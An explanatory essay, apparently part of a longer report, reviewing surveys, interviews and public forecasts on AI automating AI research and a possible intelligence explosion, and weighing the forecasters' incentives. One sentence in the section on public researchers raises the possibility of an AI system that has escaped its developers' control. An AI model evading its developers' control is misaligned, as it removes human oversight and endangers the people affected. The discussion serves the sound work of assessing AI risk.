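Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. The team found seven through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. It invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. Those who accepted probably found the subject more interesting, and perhaps more plausible, than those who didn't.

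Twenty of the 25 people interviewed considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up coding, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

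Researchers disagreed mainly about whether AI needs conceptual breakthroughs. Most of those at the leading companies thought steady improvements would be enough, while academics more often thought breakthroughs would have to come first. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another turn out to be wrong, and that their managers encourage them to discuss self-improvement. One PhD student said that academics who raise it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Believers tend to leave universities for the companies, which widens the difference of opinion between the two groups, and the companies have investors to impress. Both groups therefore have social reasons for their views, and the interviews don't show how much those reasons, rather than the evidence, shape what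 each group believes.

There is now evidence on two of the milestones that interviewees suggested. A researcher at a leading company expected METR's time horizon to double every four months and thought it might need five more doublings to reach 40 hours. At that pace, it would have reached 40 hours in spring 2027, but GPT-6 Astra reached roughly that level about six months earlier. A PhD student wanted to see AI propose a new approach to post-training and show that it worked on a large model. A year later, two leading models failed at a similar task in Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

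The exact counts are somewhat uncertain. One person developed the categories, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems to themselves, but in the main text they report that only half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected this.

### Putting numbers on a speed-up

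METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study with eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting other events. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI would progress as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines the amount of computing used with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. A threefold speed-up in this measure could therefore come partly from buying more chips.

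The median expert gave the threefold speed-up a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. When both groups were asked to suppose that AI had outperformed people on month-long open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Success on day-long tasks would have given either group little new evidence, since many already expected it by 2027.

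Experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences. Participants estimated the probability of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold speed-up. Experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence, but superforecasters were divided on this and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. There were so few participants that one or two people changing their answers could have moved these medians a long way.

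*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a larger project that surveys experts, superforecasters and the general public every month. The spring 2026 survey covered "artificial general intelligence", defined as AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Someone who held all these views would put the overall chance at 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

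This panel has a short track record, and its forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute designed a survey around the idea that AI improving AI could cause an explosion of capabilities. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest task that AI could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before that survey closed.

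Earlier surveys of AI researchers show how much the wording of a question matters. AI Impacts surveyed 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In the second survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the first. But when the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Those answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is made up of tasks. The survey's designers warned that AI experts may not be skilled forecasters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested the survey might be biased towards alarm, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that critics have misunderstood and underrated its methods.

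Two other large surveys asked about worries or policy, and neither gives a probability for an intelligence explosion. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation), the team concludes that they are not, but it doesn't treat the responses as predictions. By contrast, Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

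### What prominent researchers say in public

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues presents both an analysis and a public position. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and think governments should take full automation seriously. They call an explosion possible but describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they give no probability.

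Their case for preparing now depends on the stakes and on how little time there might be to react. In addition to reporting rules, they propose outside auditors inside some companies, methods for verifying international agreements, and war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. In a news article, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) made the claim sound stronger by writing that self-improving models "will create" an explosion. The paper uses "could", and the article later adds that the authors consider an explosion far from certain.

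Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned of a "real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to make deliberate pacing possible. A slowdown could cost these employees money, which makes their warning more credible. But the warning also implies that their companies' products are extremely powerful, so it doesn't go entirely against their interests.

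In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

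Much of this is compatible with Chan and colleagues' position. A laboratory could make ten years of progress in one while hospitals and courts took a decade to change how they work. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. The disagreement is mainly about how much protection these delays offer, since delays that slow the spread of useful products wouldn't necessarily slow an AI system that had escaped its developers' control. Naam goes further and questions whether the loop is strong enough to cause an explosion at all.

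Even co-authors can disagree about dates. In a 2026 post quoted on the website of Apolo, an AI company, Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the Chan paper with Clark, gave self-improving AI a 10% chance within two years and 50% within five, according to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026). Clune said this in July 2026, so his two-year period ends about five months before Clark's deadline, yet Clark's probability is at least six times as high.

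Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Clark means a system that could plausibly build its own successor, even if it hasn't done so or started an intelligence explosion. Schlak also interviewed Zitong Yang, who had just written a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI. Yang was unsure whether AI would ever improve itself without people, because AI is still poor at judging its own results.

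### Is AI 2027 coming true?

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, describes an intelligence explosion during 2027. In the scenario, AI starts the year carrying out research tasks under human direction. It then does open-ended research by itself, and finally improves itself faster than people can follow.

By the end of 2026, reality roughly matched the scenario's starting point. OpenAI's "research intern" does well-defined research under human direction, but the agents in the shadow evaluations failed at open-ended research. Events may be moving faster than in the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level they say came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. That counts in the scenario's favour,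 but its most important predictions are about a year that hasn't started.

The forecasters had already moved towards later dates. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the best human researchers and no AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of such a system before 2029 at only 50%. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

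Their simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in a straight line, mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. But before the adjustment, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026, and they haven't established why the model was wrong.

METR's report influenced the new forecast more than any other evidence, and METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's pace had really increased only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of only 1.24, and much of the reason for the new dates would disappear.

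Other commentators also revised their views after the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, though Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees with sceptics that current models are less productive because they cannot learn as people do. When many people revise their forecasts because of one report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

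### How much weight can these opinions bear?

Many of the best-informed people have a stake in the answer. Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI, and Clark co-founded Anthropic. One founder interviewed by Field and colleagues pointed out that laboratories have to keep showing investors growth to raise billions more each year. People outside the companies can have a stake too. The AI Futures Project now campaigns to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and a forecast of imminent danger supports that campaign. Sceptics known for doubting an explosion could also lose credibility if one happens.

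These forecasts can't simply be averaged, because they concern different events. Field and colleagues told interviewees that an explosion eventually continues without people, but Chan and colleagues' definition doesn't require this. Someone could consistently give Clark's fully automated research a 60% chance by 2028 and the pilot study's threefold speed-up only 20%, for instance if they expected a shortage of compute to slow the automated researchers.

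No one has a track record of predicting intelligence explosions, since none has happened. Forecasters have recently underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, but Good overestimated progress when he predicted an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. A forecaster who correctly predicts next year's benchmark scores may still be wrong about what happens once AI does all the research.

The best reason to take insiders at AI companies seriously is that they have sometimes known more than outsiders. In August 2026, Anthropic's private estimate of its own speed-up was just under twofold, but a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model. The project's forecasters were not sceptics, but they couldn't see Anthropic's internal data. The companies' advantage is greatest on questions about the present, such as how quickly their unreleased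 models are improving. They have no private data on how a fully automated laboratory behaves, because nobody has built one.
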